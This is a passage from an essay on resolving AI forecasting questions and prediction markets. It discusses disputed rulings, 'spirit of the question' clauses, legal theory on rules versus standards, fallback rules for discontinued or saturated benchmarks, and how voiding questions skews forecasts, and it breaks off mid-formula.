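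Polymarket could have prevented the argument by defining its main term: "An AI gets a gold medal if IMO coordinators give its answers a score at or above that year's gold cutoff. It need not be a contestant or open source." The remedy for "Nothing Ever Happens" was to leave out an event that couldn't occur before the deadline.

### Forecasts that never had criteria

Executives and scientists often make predictions in interviews without giving detailed resolution criteria, so whoever grades the predictions has to write the question after the answer is known.

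In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a forecast for 2025 and grades it "Missed". Whether the grade is fair depends on whose code the grader includes and what the grader treats as code. The table shows an invented AI lab and the rest of its industry.

| Code counted | Lines written | Lines by AI | AI's share |
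|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's finished products | 1 million | 0.7 million | 70% |
| The lab's products and temporary scripts | 5 million | 4.5 million | 90% |
| All code in the industry | 105 million | 34.5 million | 33% |

AI has done the same work in every row, but the forecast comes true only in the middle one. Temporary scripts matter because AI can produce huge numbers of them, and an engineer may run one once and delete it. The word "writing" is also unclear, because a grader would have to decide who wrote a function that a model drafted and an engineer then half rewrote.

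"The code", with no qualification, most naturally means code in general, which supports the Ledger's verdict. A reading limited to Anthropic's own code favors Amodei more, but only Anthropic has the records to check it. A usable version would be "AI models will have written at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers add to its products in September 2025, according to an outside auditor." This narrower claim might have resolved differently.

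The Ledger's grading of a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, is better documented but more open to objection. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". The Ledger counts the forecast as met if AI had displaced human radiologists by about 2021, as shown by falling demand or headcount. It grades the forecast "Missed", citing a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 to 36,024 (17.3%).

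Those figures are good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but they provide little evidence about his prediction that software would become better than radiologists at reading scans. Employment could grow even if the prediction came true, because radiologists do other work, hospitals adopt tools slowly and demand for scans can rise. The figures also cover 2014 to 2023, starting two years before the forecast and ending two years after its deadline. A fairer criterion would have compared software with radiologists on the same scans by the end of 2021.

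According to the Ledger, two AI models independently agreed with this verdict. Their agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the evidence was misread, but if the models applied the same rubric, it can't show that the rubric fits what Hinton said.

By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. Under a reading that made the coding forecast a hit, the Ledger's headline success rate would have been 40% instead of 20%.

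### What caused the disputes

*Unstated test conditions* caused most of the arguments on Manifold. Question writers had thought much more about what an AI would achieve than about how someone would run the test. Disputes arose over hints, repeated attempts, self-grading and unreleased models, each of which the writer could have settled in a sentence. These disputes are the easiest to prevent, though nobody thinks of every condition. Christiano's terms ran to well over a thousand words and included a rule for dividing time among problems if a company reported only some of its running times.

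*A source can fail* because it measures something other than the event, as in Polymarket's Olympiad market, or because it changes. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The *New York Times* published a figure within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first figure because its criteria required only that a major news source publish the number. A Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town used maps from the Institute for the Study of War as its source. A few hours before the ruling, the map was edited to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the market Yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute said the edit had not been approved.

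Markets on which company has the best AI model are always at risk of a disputed resolution. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) describes one on Kalshi that uses LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Such rankings shift as votes come in, two models can tie, and different display settings can produce different orders. The criteria therefore need to specify the exact list, the time of day and a rule for ties. Rankings on simpler subjects can also cause trouble. A reader of *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) complained that Kalshi had settled its markets on the first- and second-ranked iPhone apps to the same app at the same time.

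The problem with "90% of the code" is its vague denominator, which better evidence about what AI has written can't fix. A forecast that AI will do half of all work or make most scientific discoveries would have the same problem.

A judge with a stake in the outcome can turn a small ambiguity into a serious dispute. Yudkowsky had the power to declare that he had won his own bet, and OpenAI chose the people who graded its proofs. Neither appears to have abused that position, but losers have less reason to accept a ruling from someone who benefits from it. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* reports that a Manifold user who had lost a large sum of play money tried to clear the debt through a wrong resolution of a market on Canada's elections. The attempt failed and left the user 5 million in debt.

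Platforms' incentives can also contribute to disputes. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* argues that if Polymarket doesn't reimburse traders after a wrong ruling, it has a strong incentive to open markets quickly rather than word them carefully. *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over a market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. People holding Yes pushed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. With two minutes left, an employee recommended No. When it became clear that Yes would still win, the staff changed their recommendation to match. *Mantic Monday* considers this the only real breakdown among the disputes it covers. The case makes the finding that token holders never overrule Polymarket's clarifications less reassuring.

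### How often rulings go wrong

No platform appears to publish the share of its AI questions that it voids or reverses. *Mantic Monday* estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month on all subjects and Kalshi closer to five thousand. The few famous disputes are a tiny fraction of these totals, and the column concludes that some bad rulings are no surprise. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* also says that Polymarket's failure rate didn't seem that bad.

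Neither is a measured rate, and AI questions may well be disputed more often than average, because many of the thousands of monthly markets are about sports, where a league publishes the score. Counting only famous disputes also misses small markets where nobody had enough at stake to complain. The market on public Olympiad models had 35 traders, and its disputed ruling would never have made the news.

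Counts of voided questions can also mislead. Manifold lists a cash-prize version of the Yudkowsky–Christiano market as N/A, dated December 9, seven months before the 2025 contest. Manifold evidently closed that version for a reason unrelated to the result, while the play-money market stayed open. A simple tally would count it as an AI question that nobody could resolve.

A researcher could estimate how often AI questions get disputable resolutions by taking a random sample of, say, 300 resolved AI questions and having people who held no position in them rule again from the criteria. If none of the new rulings differed from the originals, the true rate of disagreement would very probably be below 1%. If 30 differed, readers would have reason to doubt about one AI resolution in ten.

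## Clauses that tell judges to follow the spirit of the question

Most of the arguments over AI and the Mathematical Olympiad began with a case that the question's author had not considered. An author who expects such cases can add a *spirit clause*, a sentence that lets or obliges the resolver to follow the question's purpose where the wording fails to capture it. Authors use "the spirit of the question" to give resolvers three different powers. The table applies each to the invented question about an AI-written bestseller, whose fine print lets a person correct typing errors but not write or rewrite sentences.

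| Form | When the resolver can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | The criteria don't cover the case, or have two reasonable readings | An editor deletes two chapters without changing a sentence |
| Override | The criteria are clear but give an absurd result | The newspaper lists an AI-written novel by mistake and removes it the next day |
| Amendment | The author wants better criteria after people have forecast | In 2028 the author adds that the book must stay on the list for four weeks |

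A tie-breaker is the mildest of these, because the criteria gave forecasters no definite answer for the resolver to overturn. An override can turn a literal Yes into a No. An amendment changes the question for everyone who has already forecast, even if nothing unusual has happened.

Real clauses often mix the three forms. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, which summarizes past rulings by UMA's voters, says these precedents supplement a market's written criteria and do not override them. It later says that "intent prevails over literal interpretations" where the market page makes the intent clear. The first statement describes a tie-breaker and the second an override. In *Zvi’s Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz promises to fix any description that is ambiguous or unintentionally misses the question's clear intent, as soon as someone points it out. That promise covers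 all three forms, and anyone who bets on a flaw nobody has pointed out does so at their own risk.

### The argument for discretion

David Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* proposes principles for resolving forecasts and borrows its main distinction, between rules and principles, from accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, while the international system relies more on general principles such as honesty and consistency. A company might end its financial year on December 18 to leave out a big loss on December 23. This plainly violates the general principles, but detailed rules prevent it only if one of them covers when financial years end.

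Manheim argues that the resolver should let the question's intent guide the ruling, because no question author can foresee every case and a literal ruling on an unforeseen one may have little to do with what people wanted to know.

It is hard to dispute that written rules leave some cases unsettled, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explains why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles or roller skates. Hart calls this *open texture*. A general term has plain cases, and beyond them whoever applies the rule has to make a choice. Rule makers can't remove the problem by writing more, because they can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the ones they have never imagined. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never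 have considered an electric toy car, or decided whether a child's enjoyment of it matters more than a little noise.

The toy car is also a problem for spirit clauses, because a resolver can follow a purpose only if it covers the case. Metaculus' weak AGI question required a "unified system", but its author probably had no view in 2020 about an AI agent that trains its own game-playing program. A resolver who looked for the spirit of the question there would have to invent some of it. Manheim's first step shows that someone will have to make a choice, but the author's intent may not settle it.

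For the second step, Manheim gives the example of a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020, which could turn into a forecast of how fast governments deployed tests. That would be bad for readers, but less so for forecasters who had noticed the problem, since their scores would still measure how well they predicted the official count. Manheim points out that forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers want the resolution to match the question's intent. A literal ruling makes forecasters' scores meaningless mainly when some of them forecast the question as written and others forecast what it was meant to ask.

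The conclusion is broader than these two steps support, and Manheim narrowed it in the comments when a reader pressed him. He wrote that intent should decide between readings when the wording seems ambiguous, but shouldn't change the resolution when the wording is clear. His essay makes one exception, for questions whose named source has been discontinued, which he would resolve by what actually happened.

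Manheim also suggested looser criteria from the start. A question on whether Democrats will pass the gun bill H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate is precise, but it could resolve No if Congress put the same measures into another bill. He would rather ask whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" that limits straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. This wording is closer to what a reader cares about, though Manheim admits it is harder to resolve.

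The reader also objected that wording that is clear to one person may be unclear to another, which is difficult to answer. The reader had seen a forecaster struggle with a question that both its author and the reader found completely unambiguous. If one puzzled forecaster is enough to make a question ambiguous, a resolver can use a tie-breaker on almost any question.

Lawyers have argued about the same boundary since 1958. Schauer (2008) recounts the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications, and Lon Fuller replied that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a ban on vehicles in a park, applied to an army truck that local patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but few people would think the ban was meant for it. If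 Fuller is right, a resolver always needs the question's purpose, even to decide that the wording is clear, so tie-breakers and overrides can't be separated.

Hart's view works better for most forecasting questions, because so much of their text is numbers and dates. A judge can see that 89% falls short of a 90% threshold without knowing why the author chose that threshold. Fuller's view works much better for terms such as "unified system" and "AGI".

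### The argument against discretion

Metaculus tells authors that their criteria should leave "little room for discretion" and limit later disputes about who was right. Forecasters earn points according to the ruling, so if the resolver can depart from the text, they have to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event.

Some traders have left or cut back for this reason. The reader who pressed Manheim had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after what the reader saw as a change to the criteria of its US election market. The reader thought the harm from uncertain rulings outweighed the benefit of an occasional more correct one.

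Forecasters do need to predict the ruling, but discretion makes that harder only if the resolver is unpredictable. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for an AI question:

| | Criteria literally met | Criteria not met |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose met | 40% | 20% |
| Purpose not met | 5% | 35% |

The forecaster should say 45% if the resolver always follows the letter of the question, 60% if the resolver always follows its purpose, and 52.5% if the resolver is equally likely to do either. In the last case, there is a 25% chance that the outcome will depend on which approach the resolver takes. A resolver who consistently follows either the letter or the purpose is easier to forecast than one whose approach is unknown.

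UMA's voters have sometimes been unpredictable in this way. Polymarket Guide compares two markets whose rules allowed a ruling based on a consensus of credible reporting. In the market on the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix, voters rejected that consensus and insisted on official confirmation from IndyCar. In the market on the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, a consensus was enough and nobody disputed the outcome.

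But strict reading can be hard to predict too. The same guide describes "dispute hunting", in which people challenge a ruling because a source hasn't published the result in the exact form required, although nobody doubts the result. Voters have waited for the Federal Register to list a president's executive orders even when the White House's pages already gave an accurate count, so traders in such markets have to predict how pedantic the voters will be.

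Metaculus also relies on a question's purpose more than its contract analogy suggests. On a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, it would use common sense as an unwritten tie-breaker and exclude the bombings of 1945. It was more cautious with a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, but the question's author didn't know this, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. Forecasters could easily have disagreed about whether the existing feature counted, while no sensible forecaster could have thought the Japan question was about 1945.

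The case against giving judges discretion is therefore strong for clauses that allow amendments or broad overrides. It is much weaker for a tie-breaker that applies only where the text gives no answer, because forecasters have to guess about those cases anyway.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

A question writer still has to decide which odd cases to settle in advance and which to leave to the resolver. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the same choice in law. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, fixes what the law requires before people act. With a *standard*, such as a ban on unsafe driving, a judge decides afterward what the law required. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

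Suppose a rule for an odd case takes an author one hour to write, and settling the case without a rule would take 20 hours of argument. Writing the rule saves time on average if the case has more than a 5% chance of coming up. At a 2% chance, leaving the case to the resolver means an expected 0.4 hours of argument, so the rule isn't worth writing. At 30%, it means an expected six hours, so the author should write the rule.

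That calculation leaves out the forecasters' time. If 300 of them each spend a minute wondering how the resolver would treat the 2% case, they spend five hours in total, and the rule is worth writing after all. A popular question should therefore have more detailed rules than an obscure one. Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. Similarly, forecasters can take a rule into account only if they know about it before they forecast.

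By this reasoning, the Olympiad questions should have included short rules about hints and repeated attempts, which were likely to come up. Writing rules in 2020 for every way an AI might combine several programs would have made less sense. Hart warns that people who fix the meaning of a rule too rigidly settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five subjects, she picked an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored the predictions as of August 13, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

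| Subject | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Very close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
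| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as a named favorite, or better | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

The mathematics paper is the clearest case of a verdict based on the spirit of the question. The task was to write, "from scratch", a paper that could be published in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. When Cotra announced that AI had beaten her forecast, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. She agreed that this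 made the result ambiguous, but judged the forecast beaten "in spirit" because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

A strict judge would have ruled "not yet", because the forecast's main verb is "write" and Cotra's evidence consists of proofs, not papers. The judge would then have kept the forecast open until December 31, and Cotra herself thought AI's poor writing might keep it unmet until then. Her reading is an override, since the wording does cover the missing part, which is the writing. The judge would also have had trouble applying "could get published", which doesn't require anyone to submit the paper. An editor's opinion might be the best evidence available.

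The *Pokémon* verdict depended less on the question's purpose. Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. She also compared the model's computing power with an estimate for a child's brain, and the model came out well ahead. She explained that she cared about games as a measure of how efficiently an AI learns while playing. The words "at least as well" don't specify whether to compare time or computation, so she used that purpose to decide between them.

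She was less consistent about whether a task had to be demonstrated. She suspected that the visual novels sold as AI-made had needed more human work than her forecast allowed, but she counted the task as probably done, partly because she thought a good setup could do it. She left the birthday party as "unclear", although she thought AI might well be able to organize one if someone took enough trouble. A stranger applying one standard might have judged both tasks the same way.

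Cotra's favoring Yes does not look self-serving, because it made her forecast look worse. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Her 20% forecast for the paper scores 0.64 if the answer is Yes and 0.04 if it is No. However, a Yes also supports her broader conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so she was not a neutral judge.

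Cotra could reasonably follow the spirit because she was scoring herself. She remembered what she had meant, and nobody else had staked points or money on the wording. Suppose instead that her sentence had been a market, and a trader had bought No at 80 cents because AI wrote badly. If a judge overrode the wording and resolved the market Yes, the trader would lose the 80 cents despite having read the sentence carefully and been right about AI's writing. People who had read the word "write" less carefully would profit. The trader also could not have known what Cotra was mostly thinking about in January.

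Even for self-scoring, a written purpose is stronger evidence than a remembered one, because people's memories of what they meant can shift once they know the outcome. Adding the sentence "I care about the mathematics, and a person may write it up" in January would have solved this.

Cotra also revised one of her larger milestones. In January she forecast when the leading AI company could fire all its human technical staff and be slowed by no more than 25%. By August her milestone was when the company would be better off losing those people than losing its AI agents. She disclosed the change and thought the two would happen at similar times. That is fine on a personal blog, but in a market it would amend the question, and traders would want to know how far apart the two dates could be.

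### AGI markets with draft criteria

Some AGI markets on Manifold have rules that can be amended. The rules of *AGI When?*, which supplies the countdown clock on the site's AI page, are still a draft that "may be updated to better match the spirit of the question", and traders can suggest changes in the comments.

*Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows what can happen when nobody is left to explain the spirit. The market belonged to a set of about two dozen that shared one description, with deadlines stretching to the 2040s. The description defined AGI as a system that can, among other things, "learn quickly" and "learn from experience". Then the creator deleted their account, and a Manifold moderator asked traders whether the set should copy the criteria of *AGI When?*

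Many objected. Some had apparently bet on No because the creator didn't seem likely to accept a Turing test. The moderator suggested another standard, the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could use in place of a remote employee. One trader replied that such a worker might do its job without learning quickly, so this definition was weaker than the original. Another was happy with it, but assumed that the market would resolve Yes only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people. A third asked why anyone should change the criteria just because the creator had left.

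All of them could claim to defend the spirit of the market. The moderator said the aim was only to clarify what the description meant, but choosing between these standards would have changed what some traders had bought. Copying *AGI When?* would also have tied the whole set to draft criteria. The moderator disclosed holding a large No position in these markets and preferring stricter criteria.

The moderator's own AGI market on Manifold handles this more openly. Its description tells people in capital letters not to trade until they have asked enough questions to be satisfied with the criteria. A growing list of answers settles some points. For example, passing a long Turing test is necessary but not sufficient. Other points remain open, including how much cheaper a slow AI worker must be than a person. The moderator bets in the market, but promises to explain the ruling, listen to objections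 and let someone else make the final decision if needed.

These warnings make later changes fairer, since nobody can say that the criteria looked final, but they don't remove the creator's conflict of interest. Almost every amendment that protects the spirit of an AGI question adds a condition, to stop some unimpressive system from counting. Each added condition makes the question less likely to resolve Yes by a given date, which helps anyone who has bet against it. Traders who expect more conditions should lower their forecasts in advance, and readers may mistake the lower number for pessimism about AI.

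Platforms often keep a similar power whether or not a question mentions it. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or no longer work. Kalshi's *Additional Details* says the exchange may post clarifications but has no duty to. Polymarket's *How Are Markets Clarified?* allows an "Additional context" note in the rare cases where something unforeseen happens after trading has begun.

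One of those notes caused a dispute in June 2026 over a Polymarket market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1. After the deadline, Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the market's time frame "does not qualify", according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market*. The market resolved No, and one trader claimed to have lost $500,000.

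Polymarket presented the note as context, but it effectively amended the terms for people holding Yes, because the sale now had to be public as well as complete by the deadline. They had some reason to expect that later disclosure would count. Polymarket Guide explains that in earthquake markets, the earthquake must happen before the deadline, but the official data can appear during a set period afterward.

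### What a usable clause contains

The first part of a usable clause is a stated purpose, which the author should write before the question opens. The purpose has to be specific enough to rule something out. "To track progress toward AGI" would be useless, because the traders in the abandoned Manifold markets could all have agreed with it. Metaculus asks authors to explain a question's importance in the background section, but it rarely considers that section when it resolves a question, so an author who wants the purpose to count should put it in the resolution criteria.

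The clause also needs to specify when the resolver should consider the question's purpose. A tie-breaker can apply fairly readily, for example when the text doesn't cover a case or careful readers interpret a term differently. An override should be much harder to trigger, applying only when following the text would produce a plainly absurd result that forecasters had no reason to expect. If they could have foreseen the result, some of them probably took it into account, and an override would penalize them for doing so.

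To keep the resolver from rewriting the question, the clause should forbid new requirements and changes to numbers or dates. If the question's author later thinks of better criteria, Gil suggests opening a second question with the new wording and scoring the old one on its original terms. This splits forecasters' attention, but nobody loses points to a change they couldn't have predicted. Clarifications that don't change the meaning are less of a problem, especially early on, when people can still update their forecasts without losing much.

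Finally, the clause should set an order of priority, so that the resolver knows what to follow when the criteria, the purpose and the title disagree. For the bestseller question, the whole clause could read:

> The purpose of this question is to forecast when AI can write a novel that many people choose to buy. The resolver applies the criteria and fine print as written. If they do not cover a case, or if careful readers disagree about what they mean, the resolver chooses the reading that best serves this purpose. The resolver may set aside clear wording only if following it would plainly defeat the purpose, because of an error or event that forecasters had no reason to expect. Nobody may use the purpose to add a requirement or to change a number or a date. If the purpose does not settle the case, the question is void. The title and background do not affect how the question resolves.

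Under this clause, the question can still resolve Yes if an editor deletes two chapters without changing a sentence. The fine print doesn't mention cuts, and the AI still wrote every sentence that people bought. If the newspaper lists an AI-written novel by mistake and removes it the next day, the resolver can disregard the listing, because forecasters had no reason to expect the error.

A harder case is a novel of 9,000 sentences in which an editor rewrote one. Most people would say that an AI wrote the book, but it doesn't count, because the fine print clearly forbids rewriting and it was foreseeable that a publisher would edit the text. A question writer who finds that too harsh can change the fine print before the question opens, perhaps by letting people rewrite up to 1% of the sentences.

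## Fallback rules for tests, sources and terms that go out of date

A spirit clause helps a resolver choose between readings, but it can't replace a score from a test that nobody runs any more. A question expected to stay open for years also needs a *fallback rule* for what the resolver should do if they can no longer use a test, source or term as planned. Metaculus advises authors to check that a source will still be available when the question resolves, and to name alternatives in case it isn't.

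### When a test ends

The Loebner Prize, the Turing test contest that Metaculus' weak AGI question uses as its standard, last took place in 2019. That year's contest had no human competitors, and the visitors who judged it knew they were talking to machines. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened as question 8025 on September 24, 2021. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. The question was due to close in March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on October 27, 2021.

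The resolver probably voided the question because the contest had ended. A more literal resolver could have reasoned that a contest that no longer exists will never award a medal, and resolved the question to "after 2100", the top of its range. The forecasters had put only 0.5% there, so they would have scored very badly because of a decision by the contest's organizers. Voiding the question prevented this, but it also meant that their forecasts about AI were not scored.

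An older Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. One copy of the page shows it closed and waiting for a resolution. If "silver" means the medal itself, the answer has to be No, because the contest is over. If it means a test of the same standard, the resolver has to find one and decide whether a machine passed it. Forecasters who knew the contest was over could have said 60% only if they expected Metaculus to accept a substitute.

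The problem also affects questions that depend on the silver test. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters expect AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passes. That question can run until 2075, but if nobody can date the pass, the resolver can't count the years from it.

The weak AGI question is better worded, because it accepts any test "of the type" that would win the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* uses archived web pages to reconstruct the 2018 format. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If each judge had to guess, it would fool at least two of the four only 11 times in 16 (69%), which hardly meets the question's requirement that a program pass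 "reliably".

The contest's format also changed over the years. In 2008 a judge had five minutes with each pair, the same length as the San Diego conversations in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a person. A resolver might accept that result under the 2008 rules but probably not under the 2018 rules. An author who wants an "equivalent" test should specify which year's rules it has to match.

### When a test changes

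The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because language models were scoring above 90% on older tests, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The name has since been used for several sets of questions.

| Set | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-preview | Early 2025 | About 2,700 public questions |
| HLE | April 2025 | 2,500 questions, without known errors and answers that were easy to find online |
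| HLE-Rolling | Latest version September 2026 | A continually corrected set, with some easy questions replaced by harder ones |
| HLE-Diamond | In use by October 2026 | 1,000 refined questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

Suppose someone had asked in March 2025 whether an AI would score 80% on Humanity's Last Exam before 2028. The resolver could now apply that threshold to any of four question sets. Correcting wrong answers tends to raise a strong model's score, while harder questions lower it, so the choice of set could decide the outcome. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, scores barely changed after the April 2025 revision. HLE-Rolling is a bigger change, meant to give researchers another test to use when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where most of their remaining misses come from faulty questions.

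The mathematics test FrontierMath shows how low that ceiling can be. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out a month later and addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

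Polymarket's "Nothing Ever Happens" market included a score of at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Traders were probably betting on a score that no model could reach through mathematical ability. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%, and even one wrong answer in nine would have kept it below 90%.

Indexes that combine many tests can change even more abruptly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October with two new tests and three upgraded ones. It reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model, one anyone can download, had widened from 3 points to 12. A question about whether that gap would exceed 10 points could have switched from No to Yes when the company changed its tests, even if no model had changed.

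### When a test stops separating models

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score near the maximum score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it was saturated.

A question about whether any model will score 90% on a test resolves Yes if the test saturates, but saturation is a problem for questions about which model is best. On a test with 200 questions, the score of a model that gets 95% right on average has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so which of several such models scores highest depends largely on luck. A saturated test is also a poor sign of a larger milestone, since it can't measure how far past the threshold the models have gone.

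Scores may then stop appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, the original HLE and several other tests as "legacy" evaluations. A resolver who relies on the company's scores may find none for newer models.

Leaked answers, by contrast, let a weak model get a high score. HLE has a private set of questions for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones. 60% of Artificial Analysis' index came to rely on private questions or answers with version 5. But outsiders can't correct questions they haven't seen. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and errors in them remained until Epoch's own review.

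### When a term changes meaning

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order directing US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. The same day, the president and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

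A question written in 2025 might have asked whether the US government would sign an agreement with AI companies on superintelligence before 2030, where "superintelligence" meant AI far more capable than any person. The accord arguably satisfies that wording anyway, although a strict resolver could object that it spells "Super Intelligence" as two words. A jump in the forecast that week would have reflected the government's new vocabulary rather than any change in AI.

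The criteria should define the term and fix that definition on the day the question opens, as Parallel's dictionary does with version numbers. For example, they could say, "Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work, whatever a government or company calls it." If the question depends on an official statement, the statement should count only if it describes a system that meets this definition. Otherwise, a press release that calls a tax agency's chatbot superintelligent might count.

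### What each rule does to a forecast

An author can choose among five main fallbacks, and each gives forecasters something different to predict.

| Rule | What forecasters predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Scores on a known set of questions | Errors stay, and people may stop running the test |
| Name a successor | Scores on a test that may not exist yet | The old threshold may be much harder or easier to reach |
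| Accept an equivalent test | AI's ability and the resolver's idea of "equivalent" | Two resolvers may accept different tests |
| Let judges estimate the result | AI's ability and the judges' opinion of it | Nobody can check the estimate against a score |
| Void the question | The outcome, assuming the question survives | Forecasts can be badly skewed |

Freezing the version of the test is usually the best first step, because forecasters can look at the test before forecasting. This works well for a set of questions that anyone can download, but badly for a contest that needs an organizer. Metaculus' question on long Turing tests, open until 2100, avoids relying on one organizer by accepting any well-designed test.

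Two Manifold markets on the Long Bets Turing test differ on whether another test can replace it. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* accepts an equivalent test "if Longbets no longer exists", and allows a decision by moderators or an N/A resolution if the result is ambiguous. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* excludes all other tests, which suits a market about who wins a particular wager. Accepting an equivalent test suits a market about AI, but the condition in the first market is too narrow, because Long Bets could still exist in 2030 without having run the test, and the equivalent test would then not apply.

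David Manheim objects that some fallback rules make questions worse. One example he gives is using the last value published under the old method if a source stops publishing or changes its method. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an AI will reach some score by 2029, and an independent 10% chance that the source shuts down before any model gets there. Under the last-value rule, a shutdown resolves the question No, so the right forecast falls to 63%. The resolution is clear, but it now depends partly on whether the source keeps publishing, which readers care about less.

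This is a good objection to the last-value rule, but a weaker one to fallback rules in general. A rule can keep the test's questions fixed and let someone else run the test, so the forecast is still about AI. Leaving the case open doesn't restore the 70%, because forecasters must guess whether the resolver will use the old value, find a substitute or void the question. Manheim would prefer to adapt as events unfold. The reader who debated this with him doubted that adapting works with more than a small group of like-minded forecasters, and very few public questions have such a group. The last value is fine if it is a week old at the deadline, and an author who wants to use it can limit its age to, say, a month.

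### How voiding skews a forecast

Voiding a question leaves no winners or losers, but Gil notes that people have less reason to work on a question that may be voided. Metaculus annulled its question *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which was about forecasting itself, after 185 people had made predictions.

The less obvious cost is a biased forecast. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that the resolver voids the question, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. In 1,000 possible futures, the results would be:

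| | Resolved | Voided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone happens | 200 Yes | 200 | 400 |
| Milestone does not happen | 540 No | 60 | 600 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Only the 740 resolved futures affect a forecaster's score, and 200 of them are Yes, so the right forecast is 200/740, or about 27%. On a platform that refunds voided bets, the break-even price is also about 27 cents. A trader who buys Yes at that price gains 73 cents in 200 futures, loses 27 cents in 540 and gets the money back in the rest. A reader who takes the price as the chance of the milestone will underestimate it by 13 points.

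In general, if *p* is the probability of the milestone, *a* the chance of voiding if it happens and *b* the chance of voiding if it doesn't, the right forecast is

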